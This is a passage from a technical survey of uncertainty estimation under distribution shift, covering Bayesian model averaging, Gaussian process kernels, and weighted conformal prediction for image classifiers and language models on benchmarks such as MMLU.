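The Bayesian last layer nearly solved the problem of far noise for CIFAR-10 but made almost no difference for MNIST. It also did little to separate familiar images from realistic unfamiliar ones, because confidence fell on both. AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers rose only from 0.958 to 0.964.

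A Laplace approximation over all layers lowered confidence on the MNIST far noise to 55.6%. Wilson and colleagues found the last layer sufficient on most of their tasks, but here the earlier layers mattered a great deal.

*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) addresses the remaining overconfidence by adding infinitely many ReLU features to the model through a Gaussian process. The variance then grows with the cube of the distance from the data rather than the square, so the standard deviation outgrows the score, and confidence far from the data falls to that of a random guess. The method works on networks that are already trained and doesn't change their predictions near the data. It makes the error bars grow sensibly at great distances, but it doesn't show that they are wide enough anywhere.

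### Bayesian averages on corrupted images

Most shifts in practice are less extreme than multiplying an image's pixel values by 2,000. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared the main uncertainty methods for images, text and advertising clicks on test data that differed increasingly from the training data. Every method's calibration worsened as the shift grew. Temperature scaling worked well on data similar to the training data but much less well under shift, where deep ensembles generally performed best.

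Many researchers regard an ensemble as a rough version of averaging over the Bayesian posterior, but a more accurate average can do worse under distribution shift. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but very computationally intensive way of sampling from the posterior. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian average was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a single network with standard training. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the Bayesian average was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the single network.

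The corner pixels of MNIST digits are black in every training image. These pixels have value zero, so the first-layer weights attached to them have no effect on any training output. The data therefore contain no information about these weights, and their posterior is identical to their prior. Standard training with weight decay pushes the same weights to zero.

Suppose noise gives 100 such pixels a value of 0.5 each, and the prior standard deviation of the weights is 0.1. In each network sampled from the posterior, the input to a hidden unit shifts by a random amount with standard deviation 0.1 × 0.5 × √100 = 0.5. In the single network, the input doesn't shift because those weights are zero.

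Averaging over many sampled networks doesn't remove the effect. If a ReLU's input was zero before the shift, its output was also zero. After the shift, its output is positive half the time and zero otherwise, averaging 0.2. Later layers therefore receive systematically different values than they did in training.

In a model that is linear in its weights, such as Gaussian process regression, the random shifts average out. The mean prediction does not change and only the standard deviation grows, which is the right response to an input feature that never varied before. Izmailov and colleagues note that such models typically avoid the problem because their average prediction equals the prediction from the most probable weights.

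The posterior equals the prior along any direction in which the training inputs don't vary. Black pixels are the simplest case, but the same thing happens when one pixel is always the average of two others. In convolutional networks, this applies to the small patches of the image that the first layer reads. Adding noise along the 50 directions in which MNIST images vary least hurt the Bayesian average much more than it hurt the single network. Both were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the images vary most. Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member is a network trained in the standard way.

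Izmailov and colleagues also tried a prior that gives the first-layer weights a small variance along directions in which the training inputs hardly vary. This made the Bayesian average competitive with deep ensembles on many kinds of shift, though it still did worse than a single network on low-contrast CIFAR-10 images. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

These results are about accuracy, and the remedy could be harmful when accuracy isn't the only concern. A network with zero weights on the corner pixels gives the same answer with the same confidence whatever appears there. That is right if the change is noise, but if a bright corner means the scanner is broken, it would be better for the error bar to grow. The training images don't show which case applies, so that assumption has to be built into the prior.

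### Kernels that miss unfamiliar inputs

Even with exact inference and a linear model, an unfamiliar input may not get a large error bar. In Gaussian process regression, the variance at an input x is k(x, x) minus a weighted sum of the similarities between x and the training inputs. For the squared-exponential kernel, k(x, x) is constant and similarity depends only on distance. D'Angelo and Henning point out that the sum then resembles an estimate of the density of training inputs around x, so the variance is high where data are scarce. They caution that this resemblance is likely to get much weaker in high dimensions.

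The kernels of wide ReLU networks lack both properties. For one hidden layer without offsets, Neal's kernel has the form

k(x, z) = |x|·|z|·κ(angle between x and z),

if we scale it so that κ is 1 at an angle of zero. At 60 degrees, κ is 0.61. After a single noise-free measurement at x₁, the standard deviation at x is

s(x) = |x| · √(1 − κ²).

Multiplying x₁ by any positive number leaves its angle to x₁ at zero, so the standard deviation s stays at zero however far the input moves. At 60 degrees from x₁, s is 0.79 for an input of length 1 but only 0.08 for one of length 0.1. If the input is an image, darkening it lowers s, and a completely black image has an s of zero. Bias terms in the network weaken these effects.

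The confidence theorem still holds for this kernel. Every function in its RKHS satisfies f(cx) = c·f(x) for positive c, so a measurement at x₁ determines the function along the whole ray through x₁. If the true function doesn't satisfy this condition, no norm bound B is large enough, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the narrow band along the ray contains the function.

D'Angelo and Henning tested Neal's kernel for this kind of network on pairs of MNIST digits, with 1,000 training images per pair. The lowest uncertainty for a picture of clothing was much lower than the highest for a digit. The two ranges therefore overlap, but these extremes don't show how often the model would confuse clothing with digits. In two dimensions, they found that networks of moderate width had nearly the same pattern of uncertainty as infinitely wide ones. Replacing the ReLU with a cosine gave a pattern much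 like that of the squared-exponential kernel.

Low uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs can be justified. If only two functions are possible and they differ at every input, a few measurements in one place settle which one is true and leave no uncertainty anywhere else. D'Angelo and Henning give a more realistic example with a periodic function. A kernel that only allows periodic functions had about half the squared test error of the squared-exponential kernel (0.014 against 0.029, with considerable variation between runs). But its error bars stayed small far outside the range of the data, because a periodic function repeats there.

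They conclude that good generalisation can conflict with detecting unfamiliar inputs. A prior that describes how a function continues beyond the data makes the error bars there small, whether or not the description is correct. For a network, a separate detector may flag unfamiliar inputs better than s(x) does.

### Reweighting the calibration examples

Conformal prediction does not automatically widen its error bars on unfamiliar data, because it sets its threshold using scores on calibration data. Suppose half of the calibration examples come from young patients, for whom coverage is 98%, and half from older patients, for whom it is 82%. Average coverage is 90%, but it falls to 83.6% at a clinic where nine in ten patients are older.

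The remedy in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* is to weight each calibration example by the density ratio

r(x) = (density of x among the new inputs) / (density of x among the calibration inputs).

In the example, this is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for older patients and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for young ones, assuming that the patients within each age group haven't changed. The score of calibration example i gets the share

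rᵢ / (Σ rⱼ + r(x)),

and the new input's own share, r(x)/(Σ rⱼ + r(x)), goes to an infinite score. The threshold is the smallest value that has at least 1 − α of the total at or below it. If the density ratio is correct and p(y|x) hasn't changed, coverage on the new population is at least 1 − α.

Estimating r(x) doesn't require new labels. Lin and colleagues describe the usual approach, which is to train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the two groups are the same size, r(x) is the probability that x is new divided by the probability that it is old.

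In high dimensions, even the true density ratio becomes useless. Suppose the calibration inputs consist of d independent standard normal numbers, and the shift raises the mean of each number by 0.2. In one dimension this change is barely noticeable. But the effective number of calibration examples,

(Σ rᵢ)² / Σ rᵢ²,

is roughly n·exp(−0.04d). Out of 1,000 examples, about 670 remain with d = 10 and 18 with d = 100. With d = 384, a typical new input has a weight of about 2,200, while the weights of all 1,000 calibration examples add up to about 1,000 on average. More than two thirds of the total then goes to the infinite score, and the prediction set has to contain every possible outcome. Coverage is still guaranteed, but the set is vacuous.

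In 2023, Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues took a different approach that also allows for changes in p(y|x). The user fixes a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration example, for instance giving recent ones more weight, and gives the infinite score a weight of 1. The loss of coverage depends on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For independent examples, coverage is at least

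1 − α − 2 Σ πᵢ·TVᵢ,

where πᵢ is the share of example i in the total weight and TVᵢ is the distance between the distributions of its score and the new score.

Suppose scores drift over time, so that TVᵢ is at most 0.0005 times the number of steps since example i arrived. With a 90% target and equal weights on the last 999 examples, the guaranteed coverage is only 40%. Using only the last 99 examples raises it to 85% but makes the threshold less stable. Actual coverage may be much higher than either figure, because total variation distance allows for the worst possible change in the scores.

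The formula shows how much a change of a given size can weaken the guarantee, but nobody can compute the size of the change, TVᵢ, without labels from the new distribution.

### Questions from another subject

Lin and colleagues combined the two approaches for language models. They convert each question into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, and a classifier estimates the density ratio from these lists. To keep a single new question from dominating the total, they replace its weight with the largest weight of any calibration example.

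Coverage now falls short of 1 − α by at most a weighted sum of total variation distances, similar to the one above. This shortfall is small if questions with similar representations have similar score distributions, which the user has to assume. If m is the effective number of calibration examples, the infinite score's share of the total weight lies between 1/(m + 1) and 1/(√m + 1), so with a 90% target the set still contains every option whenever m is below 9.

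The method was tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, with 16 open models and questions from 17 subjects. Calibrating on one subject and testing on another gave 272 ordered pairs of subjects. With a 90% coverage target and six options per question, the coverage of standard conformal prediction fell well below 90% on some pairs for every model. For several models, it missed the target on more than half of the pairs.

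Reweighting raised median coverage for every model and left fewer pairs below 90%, with modestly larger prediction sets. Coverage improved most on the pairs where it had been worst and changed little where it was already adequate, so the method did more than enlarge every set by the same amount. But some pairs still missed the target, and the main comparison was with standard conformal prediction rather than other methods designed for shift.

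The method also needs a batch of unlabelled questions from the new subject to set the threshold. The models included Llama 2 and Falcon, which are several generations behind the best models of 2026, so the coverage gaps may differ in size for current models.

### The same questions under different settings

Calibration can worsen when the model changes, even if the questions and correct answers stay the same. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions after pretraining, but much less so after the further training that turned it into an assistant.

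Much smaller changes, such as lowering a model's numerical precision to save memory or changing its temperature, can also break a conformal guarantee. Suppose there are two options and the correct one's score is 2 below the other's. The correct option has a probability of 27% at a temperature of 2, but only 1.8% at 0.5. A rule calibrated at the higher temperature might keep every option above 20%, so it would include the correct option at that temperature but exclude it at 0.5.

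The drop in coverage on MMLU-Pro that Doula and Mühlhäuser found, mentioned earlier, is an example. They ran the models, which had 1.5 to 7 billion weights, at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, and calibrated them under each of twelve combinations of precision and temperature. The table adds the worst case and two other benchmarks, again with a 90% target and averaged over the models:

| Benchmark | Calibrated under the same setting | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
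|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

The last column averages the results from each model's worst calibration setting. Pooling the calibration data from all twelve settings didn't solve the problem, as coverage on MMLU-Pro was 68.6%.

The effect was strongest when the models ran at a low temperature. When Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the 4-bit precision but averaged over all four temperatures, mismatched calibration gave 84.2% coverage on MMLU-Pro instead of 63.9%. The effect also varied between models. On DBpedia-14, with the original running setting, average coverage under mismatched calibration ranged from 79.5% for one model to 94.6% for another. A developer therefore can't predict from one model how much coverage another will lose.

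Developers can control changes of settings, unlike changes in the world, so the simplest solution is to recalibrate whenever the settings change. If the settings in use are unknown, developers can compute a threshold for each possible setting and use the largest. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that this gives at least the target coverage under every setting considered, as long as the distribution of questions doesn't change. In their tests, using the largest threshold restored coverage in nearly all cases but made the prediction sets larger.
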